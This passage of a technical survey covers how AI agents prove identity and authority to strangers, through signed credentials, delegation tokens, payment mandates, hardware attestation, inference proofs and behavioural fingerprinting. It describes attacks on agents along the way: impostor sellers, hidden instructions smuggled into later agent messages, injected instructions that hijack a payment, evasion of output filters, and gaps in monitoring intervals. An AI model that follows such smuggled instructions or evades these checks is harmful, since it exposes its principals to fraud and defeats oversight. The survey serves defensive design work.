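Many designers conclude that identity checks should run in ordinary code before the model reads anything. Kroehl, whose company runs a credential system for agents, lists Anthropic in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) among those who hold that the model alone can't secure an agent. The paper also lists Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues among those who warn against putting a language model in sole charge of security procedures.

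Code that checks a signature against a public key gives the same result however persuasive the message is. In the case of the false display name, a few lines of code could have compared the sender's user ID with the owner's in every channel, without relying on the model to do so.

In the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, described earlier, external checks raised the share of attempts stopped from 43 to 84 percent across 14 kinds of attack. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before (92 percent of the time, compared with 91), and the checks added about 0.17 milliseconds per request. When code alone could settle the question, such as whether a certificate had expired, the checks stopped every attempt on all five models.

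The results were weaker where the outcome still depended on what the model did. A rule forbidding agents to change another organisation's records raised the stop rate for such attempts from 16 to only 71 percent, because it took effect only when the agent used the database function it covered. The checks achieved almost nothing against collusion, where the stop rate was 32 percent. In that test, a single request gathered private data from two offices. A legitimate task across two offices would look the same, so the system could only flag the request for later review.

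Even when code checks identity, the model still makes several decisions that an attacker can target. One is which name to check. If a principal asks for "the usual office supplier", code can confirm that a seller holds the key of the company it claims to be, but the model has to decide whether that is the company the principal meant. An impostor that registers a similar name and obtains a valid certificate for it will pass the code's check, so it only has to mislead the model.

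The model also chooses among verified sellers, based partly on their own descriptions, and judges everything a verified seller writes afterwards. eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* reports on an attack that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks call agent session smuggling. A malicious agent uses the trust it has gained in an A2A conversation to hide instructions in later messages. Checking every message's signature would not stop this, because the messages really do come from that agent.

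The model may also have to decide when to stop and ask for authorisation. Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause in the middle of a task to request it, and the request passes up the chain of delegation until it reaches someone who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. If the model decides when to pause, it may not do so once an impostor has convinced it.

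Code can still limit the damage from a wrong decision. AGNTCY recommends tying permissions to the task instead of the agent, so that an agent with a legitimate goal has fewer illegitimate ways to reach it. Lupinacci and colleagues have some evidence that narrow permissions help. They repeated the test of requests from a fellow agent with three of their models, but instead of full control of the machine, they gave the receiving agent a tool that could only test a network connection. None of the three models ran the malicious program, though all three did when the researchers supplied a tool with more options.

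## Proving identity and authority with signed credentials

To pass a signature check run in ordinary code, an impostor needs either someone else's private key or an authority willing to vouch for the impostor's own key.

### One first contact, message by message

Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from start to finish. The sequence below, for the earlier $200 purchase, combines A2A's Agent Card with checks that several designs share:

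1. The buyer fetches the seller's Agent Card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, agents publish the card at one fixed path on their web domain, so the buyer needs only the domain name.
2. The buyer checks the card's signature. It first rewrites the card in a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and the order of entries, so that harmless differences in layout don't break the signature. It then fetches the public key from an address supplied with the signature and runs the check.
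3. The agents exchange certificates. Each checks who issued the other's certificate, whether it has expired and whether the issuer has revoked it.
4. The buyer signs its order. The signature covers the order itself, the seller's name, the time, an expiry time and a nonce, the random number described earlier.
5. The seller checks that signature against the key in the buyer's certificate and confirms that the order is still fresh and the nonce new. It then signs its reply together with the buyer's nonce, and the buyer checks the result.
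6. Each agent compares the deal with the other's authority and its own rules, and decides.

An impostor that copies a genuine card passes step 2, because the copy carries a valid signature, but fails step 5, because it can't sign the reply without the seller's private key. An impostor with its own domain, card and key passes both steps. Only the certificate check in step 3 and the decision in step 6 can stop it, and these depend on whom the buyer has chosen to trust.

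Each item the buyer signs prevents a different attack. If the signature didn't cover the order, someone intercepting the message could attach the signature to a larger purchase. If it didn't cover the seller's name, a dishonest seller could forward the order to another shop as if the buyer had sent it there. The nonce keeps the seller from processing the same order twice, but the seller has to remember every nonce until the signature expires. A seller that receives 1,000 orders a second must remember 60,000 nonces if signatures last a minute, and 86.4 million if they last a day.

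### Certificates for running programs

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving each running program its own short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues describe how SPIRE, the software that implements it, decides which programs get one. The operator registers the properties a program must have to receive a certificate with a given name. When a program asks for a certificate, a SPIRE process on the same machine checks its properties, which may include the user account it runs under, a hash of its software package and details of the cloud machine. A malicious program on that machine therefore can't get another program's certificate just by asking.

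Two programs with such certificates can open an encrypted connection in which each proves its identity to the other. The proof applies only to that connection, so if the buyer's order passes through a gateway, the seller receives the gateway's certificate instead of the buyer's.

The Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a way to carry the proof further. In *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026), the sending program attaches two signed tokens to each request. The first is an identity token, in which an issuer links the program's name to a public key. The second is a proof token, which the program signs with the matching private key. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time usually minutes away, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. Someone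 who steals only the identity token can't produce the proof token.

Campbell and Schwenkschuster also forbid the recipient from relying on a bearer token to identify the caller of such a request, because someone who stole the token could then skip the stronger check.

The proof token leaves most of the request unprotected, including the body. A dishonest gateway could change an order from $200 to $2,000 without invalidating the proof, so the buyer in the sequence above also signs the order. If a service runs on many servers and they don't all share a list of the numbers already used, a thief can resend a recorded request to a server that hasn't received it before.

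### Signed web requests

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the name they send, and anyone can send a false name. In Web Bot Auth, as Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, specify it, the visitor signs its requests instead. It adds three headers to each one:

- the signature
- a list of what the signature covers, with its creation and expiry times and the ID of the key
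- the web address where the visitor publishes its public keys

The website fetches the keys from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the keys for later requests.

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key from that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The main aim is to let a site recognise a party it has dealt with before, even if that party has since changed its keys. This helps little at first contact, unless the address belongs to a domain the site already knows.

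The website has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it looked up keys by ID alone, an impostor could first visit under its own address, so that the site stored its key, and then sign a request that named a famous company's address. The site would find the impostor's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the company. The company couldn't detect this, because the site would never contact it.

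The minimum signature covers little more than the website's name and the address of the keys. Anyone who records it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The agent can also cover the page, the type of request and a digest of the body, and add a nonce. These are all optional, though a shopping agent would need every one. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks Web Bot Auth signatures but not their nonces, according to *web-bot-auth*, a commentator's guide. It recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

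### Identifiers that the owner creates

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that points to a public key. Its owner can create it without asking a central provider. Since an impostor can create one too, evidence about the owner has to come from verifiable credentials. These are signed statements from an issuer about the identifier's holder, such as that a certain company operates the agent. The agent keeps its credentials in a digital wallet and presents them to whoever asks.

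The buyer can check the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer, but it must already trust the issuer to make that kind of statement. Otsuka and colleagues name several efforts to give agents such credentials. The company Indicio issues them commercially, and in March 2026 the Decentralized Identity Foundation received MCP-I, a specification that extends the approach to agents using MCP.

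*InterSAGE* applies verifiable credentials to an agent's advertised skills. The maker of a skill or the provider of a tool signs a statement that the agent has it. Before dealing with the agent, the buyer checks that the signature is valid, that the statement hasn't expired and refers to this agent, and that the skill needs no permission the agent lacks. RogueAgent, which won a task with a flattering card in the test described earlier, would have needed someone to sign its claim to be versatile, though the credential still wouldn't show that it was good at the task.

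### Authorities that vouch for agents

In Nguyen and Husain's Agent Trust Infrastructure, every organisation runs its own certificate authority. An agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so nobody can claim the identifier without the key. A certificate links the identifier to an organisation and a role.

The organisations share no root authority. Each organisation's authority may vouch only for that organisation's agents, and the receiving side enforces this. In the simulation, the system without defences stopped 75 percent of attempts by one organisation's authority to vouch for another organisation's agent. It stopped all of them once it checked the issuer. An attacker who takes over one authority can therefore invent agents of that organisation but not of any other.

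The prototype leaves some work for a real deployment. All eight organisations ran in a single process, so no signature was sent over a network. The certificate's expiry date was also not covered by the signature, so someone able to edit a certificate could have extended its validity.

*InterSAGE* instead places one Global Agent Registry above everyone, although several organisations could operate it together. The registry signs an Agent Identity Card for each agent:

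card = Sign(identifier ‖ public key ‖ S)

Here ‖ joins the items, and S is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. Before signing, the registry checks four things:

- the developer, by its signing key
- the code, by a hash of the software package
- the operator, by the login of a human at a provider such as Google
- the context, such as the customer account and region in which the agent runs

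Because different parties control these four facts, an attacker who takes over the operator's account can't pass off other code or claim another developer. But the registry checks the code only when it issues the card, so the operator may run different code later.

As written, the exchange in which *InterSAGE* agents prove that they hold their keys has a gap, because each agent signs a nonce it chose itself instead of the one it received. An impostor could open an exchange with the real seller, obtain a freshly signed nonce and pass it to the buyer, who would find a valid signature from the seller's key. The impostor could also compute the shared secret, since it would have all the nonces and signatures from which the secret is derived. To prevent this, each agent should sign the other's nonce together with both agents' names. *InterSAGE* is a positioning paper that leaves detailed proofs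 to later publications, so a full specification may do this.

### How authority travels

A seller needs to know both which agent it is dealing with and whom the agent acts for, known as its principal. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South called for tokens that identify both. Otsuka and colleagues explain how a login server can produce one. The agent presents its own credential and its principal's token, and the server returns a new token that lists the principal in one field and the agent in another. The seller can then apply a rule such as "this agent may order for this company, up to $500" and record who did what.

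The same exchange can carry authority between organisations. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) describes a scheme in which a calling agent sends its token and a description of its task to a gateway. The gateway exchanges the token for a narrower one, valid only in the other organisation, and forwards the request. This lets two organisations with different login systems work together, but they must first agree to trust each other's issuers.

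When an agent passes work on, the helper should receive no more authority than the agent has. *InterSAGE* expresses this as

S(helper) ⊆ S(agent)

where ⊆ means that every permission in the first set is also in the second. The helper's card can't outlast the agent's, the chain can't exceed a set length, and revoking the agent's card also invalidates those of all its helpers. When two agents meet, their session gets only the permissions that both hold, and the receiving agent can narrow these further. A careless rule at that last stage can refuse a legitimate request but can't grant anything extra.

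Suppose a principal lets a travel agent spend $500 on flights and hotels. The travel agent may let a hotel agent spend $300 on hotels, but not $600 and not on car hire, because it can't pass on authority it doesn't have. This rule applies to each hotel agent separately, so the travel agent could appoint ten of them with $300 each, and together they could spend $3,000. Enforcing a total budget requires something more, such as a shared balance that every payment reduces.

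A chain of several agents also needs a format that every service along it can read. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens work within one organisation over a few steps, but don't adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly across organisations. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no common vocabulary for permissions. If one service calls a permission "book" and the next calls it "reserve", code can't tell whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

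### Signed purchase mandates

A purchase mandate is a statement of what an agent may buy, signed with the principal's key. A principal might sign "one office chair, at most $200, by Friday" and name the agent's public key in the mandate. The seller checks the principal's signature, the agent's signature and whether the order fits the mandate. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's key, and even with that key can buy only the chair.

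Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, began with three kinds of mandate. In the first, the principal is present and approves a specific basket that the merchant has already signed. When the principal is away, the agent works from an intent mandate, which sets conditions in advance. The third, a payment mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether its principal was present.

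Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, is mainly for recognising agents. It lets a merchant tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot, and an agent that is browsing from one that is ready to pay. Visa built it with Cloudflare on the same kind of signed web requests as Web Bot Auth. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2's mandates. It links the cardholder, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one signed record, and each party sees only the parts it needs. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is also working on standards for agents.

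A merchant could use these schemes together, recognising the agent by its signed request and checking the mandate to see what it may buy. An AP2 mandate states what an agent is authorised to do, so *InterSAGE* divides the protocols too sharply when it describes AP2 as defining how agents pay and its own protocol as defining who pays whom and with what authority.

Mandates mainly protect the principal, the merchant and the bank from an agent that spends without permission. They help the buyer in the running example much less, because that buyer's problem is a dishonest seller. A valid mandate for a $200 chair also allows the agent to pay $200 to a shop that will never deliver one. An approved basket ties the merchant to a price and an item, which helps in a dispute. But a principal who has to approve each basket must be available whenever the agent wants to buy.

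### Where signed credentials fail

Agent Cards are self-declared and their signatures are optional, so an attacker can leave the signature out or sign with its own key. Under version 1.0 of A2A, clients should verify a signature if there is one, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. Clients still need their own rules about which signers to accept and how to handle unsigned cards.

Many services that agents use don't sign anything. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of more than 1,900 MCP servers, in which 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replay. Sharif did the survey himself and is proposing a remedy. These servers mostly offer tools rather than agents, but an agent that connects to one still has to decide whether the reply is genuine.

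Two strangers also need an authority that both trust. The Agent Trust Infrastructure avoids a common root by having organisations exchange keys in pairs, and *n* organisations need

n(n − 1)/2

exchanges. That is 28 for the eight organisations in the simulation and almost 50 million for 10,000. Such a federation suits regular partners better than strangers. A single registry like the one in *InterSAGE* needs only one trusted key, but anyone who steals that key can create a card for any agent.

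Agents on the open internet already share one source of trust, the certificate system for web domains. Web Bot Auth relies on it when a website fetches a visitor's keys over an encrypted connection to a named domain. But these certificates don't stop an impostor from using a similar-looking domain.

A stolen key works until other parties stop accepting it, so King and colleagues recommend credentials that last hours or days rather than months or years. Web Bot Auth doesn't define a way to revoke keys. The owner can remove a stolen key from its published list, but websites keep copies of that list. The example list in the specification lets them keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the owner removes it.

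Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster protection. These stop someone from reusing a recorded signature after it expires, but a thief with the private key can keep signing new requests. Checking a central list at every meeting would exclude stolen keys sooner, but it would add a network request to a two-second decision, and the buyer would have to decide what to do when the list is unavailable. Nguyen and Husain had each organisation keep its own list of revoked agents and did not measure how long recovery from a stolen key would take.

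Protected hardware makes a key harder to copy, but an attacker may not need to copy it. In *InterSAGE*, the agent never sees its own private key and asks an isolated part of the system to sign for it. If an injected instruction causes the agent to pay an impostor, the agent can request a signature for that payment too, and the seller or bank will see a valid signature. *InterSAGE* leaves such misuse of legitimate permissions outside its scope. It also treats a signed log entry as proof that the agent performed the action. A hijacked agent would have performed it, but the log alone wouldn't show who planted the instruction, and the principal could be blamed.

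### The person behind the agent

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents, because someone has to pay if an agent exceeds its budget or buys the wrong thing. But identification also reduces privacy, as described earlier.

A long-lived key makes it easy to link one person's activities. If an agent signs its requests to a pharmacy, a job site and a lender with the same key, the three can match their records without knowing the person's name. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and suggest keys that represent a company or a role. This works for a large service whose millions of users share its key, but not for someone who runs their own agent on a personal domain, because nobody else uses that key.

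*InterSAGE*, by contrast, ties each card to a human operator's login, which makes the operator easier to hold responsible and to track. Certificates and logs can also expose organisations, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that theirs may reveal which organisations deal with each other.

Some credentials support selective disclosure, which lets an agent show that its principal has authorised a purchase of up to $200 and withhold the rest of the credential. Zero-knowledge proofs go further and let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself. Otsuka and colleagues note that these proofs can also prevent services from linking one use of a credential to the next. But a shop that can't link an agent's visits can't build a record of the agent's conduct, which is one of the few sources of evidence about how the agent will behave.

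### What is in use and what is still a proposal

| Design | What a successful check shows | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A program with the registered properties received this name | In production use |
| WIMSE proof token | The sender holds the key linked to its name and addressed this recipient | IETF working-group draft |
| Signed Agent Card | The holder of a certain key signed this description | Published in A2A, optional |
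| Web Bot Auth | The holder of a key published at a web address signed the request | IETF working-group draft, already in use at Cloudflare |
| Verifiable credentials | An issuer made this statement about the agent | General standard exists, agent versions are early |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | A partner organisation vouches for the agent | Open-source package, tested in simulation |
| *InterSAGE* | A registry checked the developer, code, operator and context | Proposal without published benchmarks |

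The payments company Block has deployed SPIFFE and WIMSE together with OAuth. Otsuka and colleagues call this deployment one of the first real-world confirmations that the approach works. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but they don't necessarily all sign their cards.

Most of the IETF documents are Internet-Drafts, which expire after at most six months unless renewed or replaced. Anyone can submit one, and adoption by a working group gives a draft more weight but doesn't make it a standard. The proposals by King and colleagues, Sharif, and Reece are individual drafts, and King and colleagues' draft was due to expire on 16 September 2026. Web Bot Auth has gone further. Its working group planned to submit its specifications for final review by 30 April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*. The current version became a group document on 1 September,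 according to the IETF's page for *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

Work on passing authority from agent to agent is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, engineers met in Vienna to discuss forming a working group on agent communication, according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). That same month, the IETF declined a request for a session on tracing delegation, listed as *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Flanagan reports that such a session took place at the following meeting, in San Francisco.

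In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity of software and AI agents, with five areas of work that include authentication, authorisation and prompt injection. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards that would let agents from different makers work together. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the concept paper in April and found that it gave organisations no guidance on how to build any of this.

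## Checking what software is running at the moment of contact

A signature shows that someone can use a key, but the software using it may have changed since the issuer vouched for it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model on a tampered machine. To find out what software the seller is running, the buyer needs evidence from the seller's hardware. Attestation provides this evidence as a signed record of the software the machine loaded.

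### How a processor vouches for software

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The design is meant to stop even the operating system, or the company that runs the server, from reading or changing what is inside. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, present Omega, a platform that runs agents in such an area. Applied to the buyer and seller, its first exchange works roughly like this:

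1. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the first program it loads. Each program then hashes the next one before starting it. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The buyer sends a fresh nonce.
3. The seller's software creates a new key pair inside the protected area and asks the processor for a report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains its measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key. It signs with a key derived from a secret in the chip.
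5. The buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks the nonce and compares the measurements with the values it expects for approved software.
6. If everything fits, the two agents use the new key to set up an encrypted connection.

A large model normally runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which has its own memory, so the GPU has to produce a report too. In the Intel and NVIDIA setup described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the main processor only after the attestation succeeds.

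Including the public key in the report prevents a relay attack like the one described for *InterSAGE*. An impostor can still pass on an honest seller's report but can't take over the connection, because the private key never leaves the honest seller's machine. The buyer can therefore tell that the key belongs to a known program running in protected memory, which an ordinary signature wouldn't show.

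The buyer doesn't learn who operates that program. A fraudster can rent a genuine machine, run the approved software and produce a valid report, so the buyer still needs a certificate or other evidence of identity. The report also can't show how the software will respond to its next input. An injected instruction can hijack an agent without changing its program or model weights, so the measurements stay the same.

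### Knowing which measurement to expect

For the comparison in step 5, the buyer must already have a list of acceptable values. In *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for checking software in protected areas of ARM chips, each entry contains a component's identifier, its expected hash and the oldest acceptable version. The version number stops a machine from passing with an old release that has a known security hole.

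If the software is open source, the buyer can build it and compute the hash. Otherwise, the buyer has to rely on a hash from the developer or an auditor. A match then shows that the seller is running the approved build, but the buyer has to trust the developer or auditor about what that build does. A stranger's custom agent may not be on any list of approved hashes, and any change to the measured software requires a new entry.

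Nguyen and Husain's check for swapped models depends on such a list. Just before an agent runs, the check compares the agent's model, tools and system-prompt hash with values recorded at set-up. The comparison happens within one process and produces no signed report. This is enough in a simulation, but a buyer can't rely on a stranger's unsigned claim that it passed its own check.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to attest to part of an agent without publishing the rest. The processor measures an open-source program that contains a guardrail, which filters the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer then loads the private agent, which the processor doesn't measure. For each answer, the open-source program obtains a signed report with a hash of the input and the response, so a user can verify that the answer passed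 through the filter.

Jin and colleagues warn that this isn't proof of safety. In their test, the filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study the open code to learn what gets past it. The agent also used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The report covered the program that called the service but not the model that answered, and the same is true for any agent that uses a model this way.

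### How long attestation takes

Bodea and colleagues measured Omega's delays on a server with AMD processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, averaging 100 runs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the user's input and the output added about 200 milliseconds. These steps take 25.7 seconds when run one after another, almost 13 times as long as the buyer has.

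Caching removes most of this delay. Omega attests the platform once for each user and stores the measurements of the model and the agent's code, so a later request takes little more than the 200 milliseconds. A first contact saves less because, although the seller can measure its model in advance, it can't prepare a report that contains a new buyer's nonce. The prototype ran without some of the planned protection, including the trusted start-up sequence, so these figures don't describe the finished design.

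Proof-of-Guardrail was much faster. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service, producing a report took 97.8 milliseconds and checking it took 5.1. The processor had already measured the program at startup, so it only had to sign the report. Running the agent inside the protected area added more time than the report did. On one set of questions, an answer took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. The server also cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. The checks caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the report or the answer.

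A two-second meeting therefore leaves time to sign and check a report, but only if the seller has started and measured its software in advance.

### The gap between check and action

Measurements describe software as it was when the machine loaded it. If an attacker later takes over the running program, the processor can still sign the old measurements. Omega's designers exclude this case by assuming that a component keeps behaving as its measurement indicates. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls the wider pattern "checked once, trusted forever". For example, a system checks a software package's signature at installation, then relies on that check every time an agent uses the package.

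The Internet Engineering Task Force's general attestation architecture lets each user set a policy for how recent the evidence must be, according to *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026). A nonce proves that the report is new if the buyer's software checks it properly. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness in this check in open-source verification software. A deadline also helps. In *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026), the verifier rejects late answers because a compromised machine might be using the delay to hide the change.

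Repeating the check limits how long a change can go unnoticed. Keylime, a widely cited attestation system, repeats it every two seconds by default, according to *ESAU* (2026). If checks run every T seconds and the software changes at a random moment, the next check runs T/2 seconds later on average and at most T seconds later.

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated checks on agents for supercomputers. Their system, AEGIS, attests to an agent's actions instead of its software. A monitor on each machine logs the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and its network connections, and signs the log at regular intervals. A central verifier compares the log with a list of what the agent's task allows.

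| Checking interval | Time to detect an attack | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.44% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.04% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.004% |

The detection times are half the interval because the researchers launched each attack midway between two checks. An attack launched just after a check would have gone undetected for about twice as long. Even with checks every second, the four attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That is more than the 32 bytes of a typical private key, and a payment order takes only one message.

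AEGIS can catch a hijacked agent even when its software and credentials are all genuine, a case that measuring the software would miss. But the site that runs the agent has to install the monitor, and AEGIS depends on the core of that machine's operating system being trustworthy. This suits agents within one organisation, whereas a buyer on the open internet can't install a monitor on a stranger's server.

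Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail can also narrow the gap by tying the report to a particular answer. The buyer could withhold payment until it has a report that covers the seller's offer, which would stop the seller from writing the offer with other software and attaching an old report. This wouldn't protect the buyer if an attacker had taken over the approved program or planted an instruction in its input. Agents that receive work from other agents also need their own checks. Nguyen and Husain check only the agent that receives the original request, so any agent it passes work to may be running any software.

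### Asking an agent about its own state

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol meant to check an agent's current condition without special hardware. The protocol has two phases, identity authentication and state verification.

In identity authentication, the seller signs the buyer's nonce together with its own verifiable credentials, and the buyer checks them much as described earlier. This phase took about 6.5 seconds in a test on Sepolia, a public test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Nearly all of that time was spent not on checking signatures but on waiting for the network and the blockchain, where the buyer had to look up the identifiers of both the seller and the issuers. If the buyer already had the keys, it could avoid most of the delay.

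State verification starts with a readiness probe. The buyer sends a new text and asks the seller to summarise it, fetch the date and compute a hash of the text with a named tool. The probe took about as long as identity authentication, mainly because the agents had to wait for an outside language model. Next, in a context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results. This check took less than a second. The whole protocol took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once.

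A correct answer to the probe shows that the seller is online, can follow instructions and has some way to compute a hash, but not which model or tool did the work. A cheap model can summarise a short text, any program can compute a standard hash, and the seller could forward the whole task to another agent. The security proof avoids this objection by defining readiness as outward behaviour, so an agent that imitates the right behaviour counts as ready.

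The context check is even weaker against a dishonest seller. Xu and colleagues argue that passing with a false context would require forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash. But their attacker may control the agent and therefore its key, which lets the attacker sign any hash. The attacker can also compute the correct hash, because the agent took part in the conversation. The hash leaves out any hidden instructions that the seller received elsewhere. And at first contact, the two agents have no earlier conversation to compare.

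State verification is therefore more useful against accidents, such as an overloaded agent or one that has lost its memory in a restart, than against deception. The experiments measured cost, delay and throughput, not how often an impostor passes. When issuing a credential, the issuer does test which model the agent runs by looking for a hidden statistical mark in its text, but the seller can switch models afterwards. (The next section covers other ways to recognise a model from its answers.)

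### Trusting the chip maker

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the key that signs attestation reports comes from a secret in the machine's hardware. Anyone who extracts that secret can sign a report about software that the machine never ran. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to do this on the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the protection that Omega uses. The attack needs only software, not physical access.

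Other attacks, such as BadRAM from 2025 and TEE.fail from 2026, work through the memory hardware (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Physical attacks matter more between strangers than in ordinary cloud computing, because a dishonest seller may own its server and have plenty of time to open it. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that designers should stop leaving them out of their threat models.

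*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation, as well as the chip maker, endorse the machine. Renting from a large cloud provider has a similar effect because the seller can't touch the hardware, but the buyer then has to trust the provider. Jin and colleagues say openly that they trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys.

Agents running on chips from different makers can attest to each other. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which connects protected areas on Intel and AMD processors without shared trust infrastructure. The buyer still has to trust the company that made the seller's chip.

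### Proving a model's output without special hardware

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the given input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a remedy for the secret model substitution described earlier.

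Producing such a proof takes far longer than producing the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures and also describes Anthropic's system, FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents an independent design with a similar name. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured the earlier systems zkLLM and DeepProve.

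| System | Model and amount of text | Time to prove | Time to check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one GPU | 19 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s, one GPU | not given | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, spot checks of one response | 450 s, one GPU | 11 s | Song |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
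| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 s, 32 processor threads | not given | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |

(Tokens are the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The FlashProve time follows from its reported speed of 111 tokens a second.)

None of these systems can finish within two seconds, and for the three with a reported checking time, checking the proof alone takes longer than that. Cost is less of an obstacle, since Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which the buyer could pay out of its $2 gain. A proof that arrives after the deal could still help in a dispute or a random audit.

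Sable also requires the provider to run a modified model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can differ slightly between machines, so Sable uses a version that works only with whole numbers. This version's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7 percent of positions in a test text. Sable's proof also leaks information about the weights, so most companies that keep their weights secret can't use it. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token.

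Checking a random sample of the calculation is cheaper. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the verifier checks k randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding an error is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If the provider has replaced the whole model, nearly all of the work is wrong and a single check will probably find an error. If only 1 percent of the work is wrong, ten checks have less than a 10 percent chance of finding an error, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95 percent. In its default setting, Song's system accepts an answer even if almost half of the calculation is wrong. Song chose this limit because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect more than half of the calculation.

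The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* checks a sampled path through the model and is fast enough for the buyer. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying the sample takes 12.44 milliseconds. The data come to about 3.4 megabytes. Because the method checks only the sampled path, it could miss a small alteration elsewhere in the calculation.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge proofs for language models cover the calculation of a single answer but not the tools an agent calls along the way. A dishonest provider could run the advertised model, feed it an invented search result or stock level, and still produce a valid proof of the answer.

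## Recognising an agent by its behaviour

In behavioural verification, the buyer tests the seller's claimed identity against how the seller answers and acts. This needs only a conversation, so the buyer can test any agent that replies to messages, whereas attestation and proofs of inference need the seller's cooperation.

The buyer might want to use behaviour to confirm that the seller runs a particular model, is the same agent as last time, or is acting normally. The evidence is strongest for the first. Tests can often identify the model behind an agent from a few dozen answers, provided nobody is trying to defeat them. None of the tests can tell an agent from an exact copy of itself. Detecting abnormal behaviour works well in some settings and barely at all in others.

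Asking an agent which model it runs does little to identify it. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models this question ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers were correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash named an OpenAI model all ten times.

### Fingerprinting a model from one-word answers

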